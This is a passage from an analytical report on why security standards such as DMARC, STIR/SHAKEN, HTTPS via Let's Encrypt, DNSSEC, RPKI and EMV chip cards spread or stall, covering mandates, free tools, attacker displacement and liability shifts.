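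The enforcing figures are harder to reconcile. Chenard found 64% of publishers enforcing, while Länge and colleagues found 47%, though both looked at about 100,000 leading domains. Länge and colleagues applied a stricter test. They counted a domain as unprotected if its owner had exempted subdomains, which forgers can invent, and they set aside domains that asked for quarantine on only some failing messages. But in their data, these details seem to matter little for domains at reject, which make up 16.1% of the sample in a plain count and 14.7% if only those requesting full rejection, including for subdomains, are counted.

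The two figures are sixteen months apart, but the scans by Länge and colleagues showed only slow change, so growth leaves part of the gap unexplained. Chenard's 64% is best read as the high end, because Berezin's figure for the larger list, based on OpenINTEL data, is close to the one Länge and colleagues obtained with their own scanner. On that evidence, nearly half of the million most popular domains publish a record, and the owners of a little under half of those ask receivers to act on it.

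### A directive that set a date for enforcement

The US government had required more of its own agencies years earlier. On 16 October 2017 the Department of Homeland Security issued Binding Operational Directive 18-01, which applied to federal civilian agencies but not to military or intelligence systems. Agencies had 90 days to publish SPF and DMARC records for their main domains, with a DMARC policy of at least "none" and an address for reports. Within a year they had to change the policy to "reject".

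The first stage resembles what Google later asked of bulk senders. The second stage gave agencies a reason to use the reports and finish the work. The department also had agencies send copies of their reports to a central address, so it could track their progress without relying on the agencies' own accounts.

Fewer than a quarter of the covered domains had DMARC records when the directive appeared. Email-security companies that tracked these domains reported that about three quarters had the required reject policy by the final deadline in October 2018, compared with 1.1% of popular domains in Hu and Wang's scan that January.

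*The Coverage Gap* (2026), a comparison of Chile's cybersecurity rules with those of other countries, reports DMARC adoption of over 95% in the comparison countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Denmark, after their mandates. For Chilean government domains, it cites a vendor's 2024 estimate of about 12%. Chile's national response team has published advice on SPF, DKIM and DMARC, but agencies don't have to follow it. The gap is too wide to be due to chance, although the countries differ in many other ways and the figures count published records, not enforcement.

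A government can require this more easily of its own agencies than of everyone else. It has a list of their domains and can hold named officials responsible. Many government domains also send no mail, so their owners can ask for rejection immediately without losing legitimate messages. A regulator imposing the same requirement on a million private companies would have none of these advantages.

### Caller ID and the calls that lose their signatures

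Telephone companies are a harder case. A caller can falsify the number the recipient sees, much as an email sender can falsify the From address. The STIR/SHAKEN standards let the caller's phone company attach a signed statement about the number to the call. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the result to warn the recipient or help decide whether to block the call.

The signing company also states how much it knows. At the highest level, it knows the customer and has confirmed that the customer may use the number. At the middle level, it knows the customer but not whether they may use the number. At the lowest, it knows only where the call entered its network, so a valid signature can come with very weak assurance.

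Congress passed the TRACED Act in December 2019 to make phone companies adopt the standards. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, set a deadline of 30 June 2021 for large companies and gave many small ones up to two more years. Companies had to sign calls on the parts of their networks that carry them as internet data. They could either upgrade older equipment or work towards another way of authenticating the calls it carries.

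That exception has had large consequences, because a call often passes through several companies and the signature travels in a field that older networks do not have. If one company hands the call over through old equipment, the signature is lost, even if the companies at both ends have done everything the law requires. If calls changed hands three times, and each handover independently had an 80% chance of preserving the signature, about 51% of signed calls (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would arrive with their signatures.

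TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software and publishes monthly counts, found in 2023 and 2024 that fewer than half of calls had a signature when they reached the recipient's phone company. Some of the others were never signed, so lost signatures account for only part of the shortfall.

The recipient's phone company then has the same problem as Bob with an unsigned email. The call may come from a fraudster, from a small company that had more time to comply, or from an honest caller whose signature an old switch removed. Telephone numbers also have no general equivalent of a DMARC record, in which a bank could declare that it signs all its calls. Phone companies do share lists of numbers that should never place calls, such as a bank helpline that only receives them, and block calls that show one of those numbers as the caller.

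The FCC can order companies to refuse traffic, which gives it power similar to that of a dominant receiver. Since September 2021, phone companies have had to refuse calls that come directly from a company missing from the FCC's database of plans against illegal robocalls. This rule applies to the company that hands over the call, and does not require anyone to refuse a call merely because it lacks a signature. Such a requirement would do great harm, because so many legitimate calls arrive unsigned.

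The caller's phone company can work around old equipment by sending the signed statement separately over the internet, where the recipient's company can fetch it when the call arrives. This requires both companies to take part, but not every company in between. In April 2025 the FCC proposed requiring this or a similar solution for older networks. The federal email directive was easier to carry out, since an agency could publish its own records and the large mailbox providers were already checking them.

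### Power over senders, and the burden on small ones

Requirements by dominant receivers work because senders cannot avoid dealing with them, which is also the main objection to such requirements. Berezin found that Google Workspace receives mail for 21.8% of the popular domains that accept mail, Microsoft 365 for 16.8%, and the next named provider for 1.9%. The share of these domains running their own mail servers fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. Berezin warns that a single company's outage or change in filtering can now affect much of the world's email at once.

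Google's bulk-sender rules apply to personal accounts and not to Workspace, so these percentages do not measure the rules' reach. The trend also began before the rules did. Jukka Ruohonen, a commenter on Berezin's article, had found about a quarter of popular domains relying on the two companies in 2019. Even so, a company that hosts mail for so many organisations and also runs one of the largest free services can set terms that few senders can refuse.

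The way the companies change their rules adds to the concern. Yahoo does not disclose its volume limit. Google's bulk sender status is permanent. Microsoft gave senders about a month's notice and then changed the penalty in the final week. A sender that objects can ask for help with delivery, but Google offers it only to bulk senders that already meet every requirement. The FCC, by contrast, has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and defend the final rule in court if someone sues.

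Kumaran answers that Google built the requirements on open standards, so everyone who uses email benefits once senders comply. This argument has some merit, because any sender can publish the records without a licence or a private agreement, whereas in 2007 only companies as prominent as PayPal could get a provider to block forgeries of their mail. A sender that breaks a published rule also receives an error code identifying the problem, which secret spam filters usually don't provide.

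But this does not answer the objection Gamba and colleagues raised about who makes the decisions in spam filtering. In other fields they studied, people kept more influence where they could formally contest decisions or turn to independent technology. Publishing an open standard guarantees neither if two or three companies choose which parts are compulsory.

The objection about small senders is weaker, at least for DMARC. Someone who sends a few hundred messages a day to Gmail needs only SPF or DKIM and a properly configured server. Mailgun, a company that sends email for businesses, said that many low-volume senders had little to update. In its survey, 36.9% of respondents did not know about the rules. Some of them may have been at risk, but many probably did not need to know.

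Senders just above the limit may have the hardest time, because they have a large company's obligations without its staff. In March 2026 a contractor for a public service asked for help on a Microsoft forum (kho_dxc, 2026, *Failed to send emails to outlook/hotmail recipients, returns error 550 5.7.515*). The service sends 20,000 to 25,000 notifications a day, and Microsoft had recently begun returning many of them, apparently because their DKIM signatures failed. This is one person's account, but it shows that a sender's mistake can harm members of the public, who don't receive their notices.

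Small operators also have older complaints. Sean Kamath, who runs mail servers for his family, wrote in reply to Berezin that, despite his DMARC record, Google usually marks his mail as spam and Microsoft claims he is on a block list. He had considered changing his policy to quarantine but feared this would make delivery worse, and he had no time to process the reports that would show whether it was safe. Berezin replied that existing software could turn the reports into usable data after one evening of setup.

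## Lowering the cost: free tools, defaults and bundled benefits

Kamath's lack of time to process DMARC reports is also an obstacle to adoption. People in his position may adopt a standard without pressure if it takes almost no money or effort, if a supplier turns it on for them, or if it brings a benefit that does not depend on other adopters. HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic and lets a browser check that it has reached the right site, is the largest test so far of free tools and defaults. SSH is an example of how an immediate benefit can encourage adoption.

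### What a certificate cost before 2015

To offer HTTPS, a website needs a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain. A certificate authority issues it after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Browsers have a built-in list of authorities they accept, so a certificate from a widely accepted authority works for nearly every visitor. In the earlier formula *s* × *v*, the verifiers' share *v* was already close to 100%. A site's owner did not have to wait for visitors or other sites to do anything, and only had to decide whether encryption was worth the price and the trouble.

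Aas, Barnes and colleagues found in *Let's Encrypt* that in mid-2015 the five largest certificate authorities that were not free charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering a single domain name. Prices ranged from $69 to $399, although browsers treated the certificates identically. A certificate covering all of a domain's immediate subdomains cost $766 on average.

The administrator also had to generate a key, send a request, prove control of the domain, wait (sometimes for days) and then edit the server's settings. Installation alone often took over an hour, and the administrator had to repeat the whole process every year or so. About 20% of certificates lapsed before their owners renewed them. A 2013 study that Aas and colleagues cite found that only 45% of certificates were configured correctly, and about 13% were configured so badly that some visitors could not reach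 the site. Aas and colleagues had a reason to stress these problems, since they created Let's Encrypt to solve them, but Ozment and Schechter had described much the same problems in 2006.

### How automated issuance works

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015, issues certificates automatically and free of charge. A program on the web server creates a pair of keys and contacts the authority, which asks it to prove control of the domain, for example by placing a given file on the site or adding a record to the domain name system. Once the authority has confirmed this, the program requests the certificate, installs it and later renews it. Certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage automation, since few administrators want to renew them by hand four times a year.

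Automation also let the organisation afford to issue certificates for free. It spent about $3.0 million in 2018, and in January 2019 its valid certificates covered 155 million names. That is about 2 cents a year per name, not counting donated services.

However, a free certificate does not always lead to a protected site. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (Manousis, Ragsdale and colleagues, 2016) found that only 54% of the domains that had obtained certificates were using them, and about 15% had not renewed. Some owners had apparently tried the service out of curiosity, so the number of certificates issued overstates the number of sites protected, at least in the first months.

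### Defaults set by hosting companies and browsers

Many small site owners rely on a hosting company to run their web server. Before Let's Encrypt, these companies often offered no way to turn on HTTPS, or asked customers to upload a certificate they had bought elsewhere. By 2019 around 200 of them had built in automatic certificates. One group of hosting brands accounted for nearly 34 million domain names, or 27% of the publicly reachable names that Let's Encrypt covered. The owners of those names may have adopted HTTPS without deciding to. Aas and colleagues argue that having to pay for each certificate would have made automatic certificates difficult or impossible for most hosting companies to offer.

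For most of the web's history, browsers opened sites over unencrypted HTTP by default and showed no warning. In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning people who were about to enter a password or card number on an unencrypted page, and browsers later marked unencrypted sites more generally. Browser makers also reserved some new features for HTTPS, such as service workers, which are scripts that can keep a site working when the visitor is offline. A shop that wants this feature has a reason to adopt HTTPS even if its owner has never worried about eavesdroppers.

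### How much HTTPS grew, and why the causes are hard to separate

When the free service opened, less than 40% of the pages Firefox users loaded used HTTPS, according to Let's Encrypt (2017). Infosecurity Magazine's *Let's Encrypt Hits One Billion Certificate Milestone* reports the organisation's later figures of 58% of page loads worldwide in 2017 and 81% in early 2020. Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April* gives Google's figure for Chrome as 95 to 99% in 2020, with little growth since.

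Part of the gap between the two 2020 figures may come from how each was counted. Felt, Barnes and colleagues show in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* how much such figures depend on browsing habits. If someone opens nine unencrypted results from an encrypted search page in separate tabs, one of the ten page loads is encrypted. If they instead return to the search page between results, about half of the page loads are encrypted, even though they visit the same sites.

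Page loads also provide little information about small sites, because a few large ones receive so many visits. Felt and colleagues therefore tested the sites directly.

| Sites tested | First test, 2016 | February 2017 |
|---|---:|---:|
| About a million popular sites: HTTPS available | 30% | 40% |
| About a million popular sites: HTTPS by default | 5% | 10% |
| 100 leading sites, excluding Google's: HTTPS available | 39% | 54% |
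| 100 leading sites, excluding Google's: HTTPS by default | 24% | 44% |

*The first test was in April 2016 for the million sites and February 2016 for the 100.*

Felt and colleagues attribute the growth of HTTPS among leading sites to public demand and the features reserved for it, and its growth among smaller sites to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms that turned HTTPS on. This is a reasonable reading by people who mostly worked for browser makers, but their tests recorded only which sites had changed and could not show why.

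We can't tell from the timing how much Let's Encrypt contributed to the spread of HTTPS, because several other pressures overlapped with its first fourteen months. Reports of mass surveillance had already led many large sites to switch. Google's search engine ranked encrypted sites slightly higher. The US government required federal sites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016, and the password warnings began within weeks of that deadline. No comparable part of the web was unaffected by these pressures.

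Let's Encrypt can directly account for only part of the spread of HTTPS among popular sites. Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to January 2019. The number without HTTPS fell from 62,142 to 20,362, a drop of 41,780. At the end, 30,229 of the sites used Let's Encrypt. Even if all of those were new to HTTPS, at least 11,551 of the newcomers, more than a quarter, must have used certificates from other authorities. Some of those certificates may have come free with a hosting service, so the figure does not isolate the effect of price.

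Let's Encrypt's free certificates mattered more for less popular sites. A 2016 analysis cited by Manousis and colleagues found that about 90% of all domains using Let's Encrypt had never had a certificate before. But Aas and colleagues report that 75% of the Let's Encrypt sites that had stayed in the top million had previously used another certificate authority.

Hosting companies turned on automatic certificates at different times, so researchers could get better evidence by comparing similar sites on hosts that had and had not yet done so. Browser warnings and search rankings would affect both groups equally, so any difference between them would be due to the free, automatic certificate.

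### Why SSH paid inside one organisation

The programs that SSH replaced exposed passwords to anyone who could monitor the network, and many administrators were already worried about this when SSH appeared. In a 2003 case study summarised by Ozment and Schechter, Rosasco and Larochelle attributed SSH's success to its usefulness within organisations and its low cost. The new command looked and worked much like the old ones, so users had little to relearn. Rosasco and Larochelle concluded that network effects had not been a significant obstacle.

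SSH also needed a way to tell an old server from an impostor. Its client program records which servers have proved their identity and requires the same proof next time. This works well in a firm, where people mostly return to servers they have used before. It protects them only if nobody interferes with the first connection, but the firm can tell its staff separately that a server has changed over. Web users often visit unfamiliar sites, so this method alone protects them less.

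Ozment and Schechter explain a single success, SSH, after the fact and give no adoption rates for it. Their explanation still fits their model, because a firm that gets nearly the full benefit from its own internal use doesn't have to wait for adoption by other firms to reach a threshold.

### What became of the plan for DNSSEC

DNSSEC offered domain owners much less at first, because its protection depends on someone checking the signatures. The registries that run endings such as .com also had little to gain. Ozment and Schechter cited a study in which full deployment doubled or tripled the bandwidth a registry needed.

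They nevertheless expected a mix of interventions to be enough. The US government was considering a requirement for some of its agencies and was funding free software. They also counted on a bundled benefit, a proposed record in which a website would tell browsers to connect only over HTTPS. DNSSEC would let browsers detect attempts to hide or forge the record.

Browsers now support such a declaration without DNSSEC. A site can send it directly to the browser in an HSTS header, and the browser remembers it much as an SSH client remembers a server. To cover the first visit, browsers include a list of sites that have asked for this treatment. Website owners therefore did not need DNSSEC to get the benefit that was supposed to attract them to it.

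Another addition, DANE, would have let domain owners vouch for their own keys with signed records. It appeared in 2012, but Aas and colleagues found in 2019 that no major browser supported it and almost no servers used it. Site owners gained nothing from it without browser support, which browser makers had no reason to add while so few sites used it. Let's Encrypt avoided this problem by getting an established authority, IdenTrust, to vouch for it, so existing browsers accepted its certificates from the start.

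Checking DNSSEC signatures has spread further than signing, which still covers fewer than 10% of domains. APNIC Labs, the research arm of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, estimated in 2023 that about 30% of users relied on servers that check signatures. If signing doesn't affect which domains those users visit, DNSSEC protects fewer than 3% of user-domain pairs.

Ozment and Schechter warned that many customers would choose unsigned names if registries charged more for signed ones. The registries for .nl (the Netherlands) and .se (Sweden) instead gave a small discount for each signed name. Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment*, found that roughly half of the names under each ending were signed, compared with about 1% under .com. Even a small discount adds up for a company that manages hundreds of thousands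 of names and can sign them all with the same software.

*Economic Incentives on DNSSEC Deployment* (Le, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues, 2018) found, however, that many of the operators signing names in bulk did not follow recommended practice for their keys, such as how strong they should be and how often to replace them. The discount required only a valid signature, so careful key management would have cost operators more without earning them anything extra. Google's bulk-sender rules had a similar result when they accepted a DMARC policy of "none". A subsidy could avoid this by paying only for deployments that pass a quality check, but someone would have to run the checks.

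### Why routing records spread further

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) provides the signed records used in origin authentication, which checks whether a network may announce a block of internet addresses. Bucknall and colleagues say RPKI only recently reached 50% coverage. Madory and Snijders (2024) reported in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* that more than half of the routes for IPv4, the older and still common form of internet address, had valid records by May 2024.

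Creating a record is fairly easy. The address holder can usually do it on the website of the regional registry that assigned the addresses, without changing its routers, and the registry can manage the keys. By contrast, someone who signs a domain with DNSSEC must keep renewing the signatures, or pay a supplier to do so, because an expired signature makes the domain unreachable for users whose DNS servers check signatures.

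The benefit also comes earlier, because several of the largest carriers discard routes that contradict a record. This stops many false announcements from reaching the smaller networks that depend on those carriers, so a new record is useful even if most networks don't check routes against records.

A third difference is probably that HTTPS can partly replace DNSSEC, while routing records have no such substitute. If a forged domain record diverts a visitor from a site that uses HTTPS, the visitor will usually get a warning, so the spread of HTTPS reduced what DNSSEC could add. HTTPS can also keep a network that diverts traffic from reading it, but it cannot bring the traffic back. These explanations fit the two outcomes, but no study has measured how much each contributed. Coverage above half does not mean that half of all traffic is safe, because some networks do not check the routing records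 and an attacker can still forge the rest of a path.

### What the standards community concluded about gradual adoption

The Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the long-term design of the internet's protocols, has published two documents on the subject. RFC 5218, *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), compares successful and failed protocols, including SSH. It concludes that early success depends mainly on meeting a real need and being deployable in steps, so that the first users benefit even if no one else changes anything. Good technical design matters less at that stage. Success is most likely when every organisation that has to change something also benefits from the change.

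RFC 8170, *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017), advises designers to write down what each party stands to gain, divide the change into phases, decide how to measure progress and prepare in case the plan fails.

DNSSEC shows that a standard needs more than compatibility with older systems. A signed domain still works for visitors whose software doesn't check signatures, so its owner can adopt DNSSEC alone, but gains little from doing so. Let's Encrypt met both parts of RFC 5218's test, because old browsers accepted its certificates and each new site was protected immediately. The test is easier to apply in hindsight. RFC 5218 drew its factors from protocols that had already succeeded or failed, and before launch a designer may badly misjudge how much users need a protocol.

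### Whether free tools are enough without pressure

The spread of HTTPS gives some support to the idea that free tools are enough. Among a million popular sites, HTTPS availability rose from 30% to 34% between April and October 2016, before browsers began their password warnings. Small sites with no login page had little reason to fear those warnings. Hosting companies set up HTTPS for most of these sites without pressuring them to adopt it.

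Free certificates appear to have made a large difference only when combined with automation. StartCom began offering free certificates for non-commercial use in 2011, but HTTPS remained the exception. Site owners still had to install the certificates by hand and pay to revoke one.

Even with that combination, HTTPS use varied widely between countries. In February 2017, Felt and colleagues found that 63% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS in the United States, but only 36% in Japan and 29% in South Korea. Let's Encrypt charged nothing in any of these countries, so the price of a certificate cannot explain the difference. The researchers did not know whether the cause was culture, old technology or law.

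An experiment also suggests that site owners may not apply a fix even when it is easy. For *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale*, Zeng, Li and colleagues found sites with outdated or faulty HTTPS settings, told a random selection of their owners how to fix them, and did not contact the rest. Many of the faults needed only a new certificate, a changed settings file or a software update. The researchers chose faults that browsers did not yet penalise. The messages had a statistically significant but limited effect, and changing their wording made no detectable difference. These owners had already adopted HTTPS, so the experiment does not directly test whether free tools persuade newcomers, but it does show that many people leave a known fault unfixed when it has no visible consequences for them.

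The leaders of Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, said adoption takes off when ease of use is combined with incentives, and pointed to browser requirements introduced since 2017, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Bucknall and colleagues similarly credit the combination of free tools, browser warnings and the federal requirement.

Free tools also make pressure easier to apply. If browser makers had warned about every unencrypted site in 2014, they would have alarmed visitors to most of the web and pushed millions of small site owners into paying a yearly certificate fee. Once owners could comply for free, warnings did less harm to honest sites. As more sites complied, visitors saw fewer warnings, which made stronger warnings practical.

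*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask users for permission before their first visit to any public site without HTTPS. In Google's early tests, fewer than 3% of navigations triggered this warning, and most users saw less than one a week (Infosecurity Magazine, *Chrome to Make HTTPS Mandatory by Default in 2026*). Company intranets and home routers are exempt, partly because certificates for them are harder to get.

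## Effects on attackers and on those who have not adopted

When some targets adopt a security standard, attackers may turn to targets that have not, adopt the standard themselves, or give up. Targets that have not adopted it can therefore end up worse or better off when others do, even if the standard gives them no direct protection.

### Visible and hidden protection

Displacement is the movement of attacks from protected to unprotected targets. It is easier to measure with cars than with email, because police and insurers record each stolen car. A visible lock on one car gives a thief a reason to take the next one instead, but a hidden device does not, because the thief cannot tell which cars have one.

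*Measuring Positive Externalities From Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) studies LoJack, a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. After a theft, police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. Thieves are as likely to steal a car with LoJack as any other, so the owner's only benefits are a better chance of recovering the car and less damage to it. But even a few hidden transmitters can threaten a professional thief. If 3% of cars have one and a thief steals 50 cars a year at random, the chance that at least one has a transmitter is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%. That car may lead the police to the workshop where the thief dismantles the others.

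*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports Ayres and Levitt's estimate that every three LoJacks installed in central cities prevented one theft a year. Owners and their insurers received less than a tenth of the total benefit. In high-crime areas, Ayres and Levitt estimated that one more device benefited society by up to 15 times its cost. Drivers therefore buy far fewer than would be best for everyone.

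In Mexico, thieves knew which cars had the device. From 2001 Ford installed LoJack free in certain new models in four states, and its dealers advertised this heavily. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records to compare thefts before and after. The risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars, or about 119 fewer thefts a year. In states without the program, thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year, equal to 18% of that reduction. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear evidence that thieves switched to other models, perhaps because they wanted parts for particular ones. The estimates assume that nothing else changed theft risk at the same time, beyond the local trends the study allowed for.

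Anyone can look up a domain's DMARC policy, so it is visible to attackers, as LoJack was in Mexico. A forger can avoid a bank whose policy asks for failing mail to be rejected and use the name of one whose policy does not. How a mailbox provider treats failing mail is harder to see, but a forger can open an account there and send test messages. The 18% figure from Mexico does not carry over to email, because displacement depends on how well another target serves the attacker's purpose. A criminal with a list of one bank's customers, for example, has little use for another bank's name.

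Total crime can fall even when displacement is large. The European Union required all new cars from October 1998 to have an engine immobiliser, which prevents a thief from starting the engine without the key. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, found that theft in the Netherlands shifted substantially to older cars during the first ten years. They still estimated that the device halved the overall theft rate, and the journal version, *The engine immobiliser*, estimates a 40% reduction. After about ten years, thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key.

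### How displacement changes the reason to adopt

Suppose forgery costs each of 100 firms 1 a year, and a firm can stop all forgery of its own name for 1.5 a year. No firm has a reason to pay. Now suppose that some firms adopt anyway, and that a share *d* of the attacks they block moves to the remaining firms. If a share *x* of firms has adopted, each non-adopter loses

1 + *d* × *x*/(1 − *x*).

| Share of firms that have adopted | No displacement | 20% of blocked attacks move | All blocked attacks move |
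|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 75% | 1 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 90% | 1 | 2.8 | 10 |

*Yearly loss to each firm that has not adopted*

Without displacement, adoption never becomes worthwhile for the remaining firms. If a fifth of blocked attacks move to firms that have not adopted, adoption becomes worthwhile once 71% of firms have adopted. If all of them move, it becomes worthwhile once a third have. Displacement can therefore create an adoption threshold even when a firm's protection does not depend on anyone else's adoption.

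Crossing that threshold can leave the firms worse off. In this example, each ends up paying 1.5 a year to avoid a loss that was only 1 before anyone adopted. If all blocked attacks move, the firms' total loss from forgery stays at 100 until the last firm adopts. Each firm acts sensibly given what the others have done, but part of its spending goes toward shifting its losses to someone else.

Higher losses also lead people to adopt only if they are able to. A charity with no technical staff may suffer more forgery as others adopt authentication, but find it just as hard to set up. Protection that attackers cannot see instead reduces outsiders' losses, and with them their reason to pay for protection.

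### When models predict free riding or a threshold

One party's precautions can also reduce another's risk by preventing damage from spreading. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) begins with the example of airlines. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that does not screen.

Suppose an airline that does not screen bags has a 20% chance of losing 100 to a bomb in one of its own. If its partner screens, screening saves the airline an expected 20. If the partner does not, there is a 25% chance that a bag transferred from it will cause the same loss anyway, so screening helps only in the other 75% of cases and saves an expected 15. If screening costs 18, each airline will screen only if it expects the other to.

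Kunreuther and Heal found that when the parties are identical, this pair of outcomes, in which either everyone invests or no one does, occurs for a wide range of costs and risks. In some situations, the incentive to invest approaches zero as the number of unprotected parties grows. If the airline in the example had ten partners that did not screen, each independently posing a 25% risk, screening would be worth only about 1 (20 × 0.75¹⁰).

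Lelarge and Bolot (2008), in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*, modelled a large random network in which infected computers can infect their neighbours. They compared strong protection, which stops both direct attacks and infection by neighbours, with weak protection, which does nothing about infection by neighbours. Let *p* be an unprotected computer's chance of suffering a direct attack, *e* its chance of escaping infection by any neighbour, and *L* the loss from infection. If the weak protection stops every direct attack, their equations give these values for protecting one computer:

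- Strong protection: [1 − (1 − *p*) × *e*] × *L*
- Weak protection: *p* × *e* × *L*

When more users invest, fewer computers are infected and *e* rises. The first value then falls and the second rises, as in these figures for a *p* of 20% and a loss of 100.

| Chance of escaping infection by neighbours | Value of strong protection | Value of weak protection |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% (few users have invested) | 60 | 10 |
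| 90% (many users have invested) | 28 | 18 |

Strong protection leads to free riding. At a cost of 40, it is worth buying when few others have it, but not when many do. Weak protection has a threshold instead, and at a cost of 15 it is worth buying only after many others have bought it. Lelarge and Bolot also found that improving a technology can reduce its adoption, possibly because better protection for adopters also makes non-adopters safer.

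The result therefore depends on whether a newcomer gains more or less from adopting as others adopt. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) gives conditions under which the best amount to spend on protection always rises with the security of the network. Signing email also becomes more valuable to each sender as adoption spreads, but for a different reason, since a signature is useful only to receivers who check it. Attacks that shift from adopters to non-adopters strengthen this effect in email by giving non-adopters more reason to adopt. But if widespread authentication made fraud so unprofitable that criminals gave up, non-adopters would benefit without adopting.

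### The liability shift for chip cards

Payment cards show how a rule about who bears losses can change these incentives. A thief can copy the fixed data on a card's magnetic stripe onto a counterfeit card, while a chip produces new data for each transaction. The chip can prevent fraud only if both the issuing bank and the shop have adopted it.

US card networks changed who pays for fraud instead of requiring chips, according to *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018). Until October 2015, the issuer generally bore the loss from counterfeit cards used in shops. From then on, the shop bore it if the issuer had adopted the chip and the shop had not. This rule, called a liability shift, puts the loss from fraud on the party that has not adopted the standard.

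| | Shop accepts chips | Shop does not accept chips |
|---|---|---|
| Card has a chip | Issuer pays | Shop pays |
| Card has no chip | Issuer pays | Issuer pays |

*Who generally bears the loss from counterfeit fraud in a US shop since October 2015*

The rule rewards even the earliest adopters. When a bank issues chip cards before any shop can read them, the chips prevent no fraud, but shops, not the bank, pay for counterfeits of those cards. A shop can then avoid these losses by installing a chip terminal, which prevents the fraud even if no other shop has one. The bank gains whether or not shops install terminals. Before the rule, most of the savings from a shop's terminal would have gone to its customers' banks.

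Chip-card terminals spread quickly after the rule took effect. ATM Marketplace's *Visa charts 70 percent drop in card present fraud post-EMV* (2018) reports that 392,000 US storefronts accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 2.7 million in December 2017. The later figure was about six in ten storefronts, which implies that fewer than one in ten accepted chip cards just before the rule took effect. The number of Visa chip cards rose from 159 million to 481 million over the same period.

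Hayashi and colleagues compared merchants' fraud losses in the year to September 2014 with those in the year after the liability shift. In the earlier year, merchants lost about $10 for every $100,000 of in-person card sales. After the shift, they lost $92 for every $100,000 of magnetic-stripe sales but only 20 cents for every $100,000 of chip sales. The difference shows how much a merchant could save by adopting the chip, but it exaggerates how much fraud the chip prevented, because issuers still paid for most fraud on chip sales and now passed more stripe losses to merchants.

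| Type of merchant | Fraud loss per $1 million of stripe sales | Chip share of in-person sales |
|---|---:|---:|
| Department, big-box and clothing stores | $2,543 | 32% |
| Grocery, food and drug stores | $1,256 | 46% |
| Travel | $896 | 18% |
| Restaurants | $299 | 13% |

*Year to September 2016, by value of sales*

Hayashi and colleagues conclude that merchants with more to lose adopted chip payments faster. The pattern is rough, since grocery stores adopted more than department stores despite smaller losses. Firm size may also have mattered. New terminals needed certification before they could process chip payments, and small and medium-sized merchants may have waited longer for it. Merchants still waiting had to pay for fraud even though they had bought the equipment. In July 2016 Visa stopped issuers from passing counterfeit losses under $25 on to merchants.

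Counterfeit card fraud fell steeply at merchants that adopted chip terminals. TechTarget cites Visa's figure of a 70% drop between December 2015 and September 2017, and Visa's *Card-present counterfeit fraud down by 82% thanks to chip* (2018) reports a larger decline after three years. Both are Visa's own before-and-after figures. They are consistent with the chip's expected effect, but they do not show how much fraud moved elsewhere.

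Some of the fraud probably moved to petrol stations, which the card networks had exempted from the liability shift until October 2020. Their loss rate rose from $13 to $53 per $100,000 of in-person sales. Since the rules on who paid for fraud there had not changed, Hayashi and colleagues took the rise as a likely sign that criminals were making heavier use of magnetic-stripe cards while they still could. Part of the rise may be due to differences in which companies supplied figures for each period.

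Fraud also rose in purchases made online, by phone or by mail, where no terminal reads the chip. Federal Reserve figures cited by Hayashi and colleagues show that fraud on remote credit-card purchases rose from $155 per $100,000 of sales in 2015 to $187 in 2016. The rate for debit cards rose similarly. Because these are rates, growth in online shopping alone cannot explain the increases. Remote fraud also rose in many other countries after they introduced chips, so displacement from in-person purchases is a likely cause, though two years of US figures cannot show how much it contributed. The liability shift did not cover remote purchases, where merchants generally already paid for fraud.

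### Attackers who authenticate their mail

Criminals can also keep using email and meet the standard themselves, for example by sending authenticated mail from lookalike domains. Sendmarc, which sells protection against such domains, describes them as having small spelling changes or a different ending. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) from APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing, ranks the registrars most used by scammers who pose as business contacts to obtain payments. These scammers therefore do register their own domains, but the ranking does not show how many imitate a real company's name.

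Criminals can also take over a genuine account, whose mail passes authentication because it comes from the account's usual provider. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (Luo, Young and colleagues, 2024) examined mail delivered to thousands of organisations, using detectors from the email-security company Barracuda to identify phishing. More than a third of the phishing came from highly reputable networks, including Amazon's and Microsoft's. Receivers cannot simply block these networks, because nearly all the mail they send is harmless.

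| Checks passed, January 2020 | Clean mail | Phishing |
|---|---:|---:|
| SPF or DKIM | 39.6% | 23.3% |
| Both SPF and DKIM | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| DMARC | 30.0% | 10.4% |

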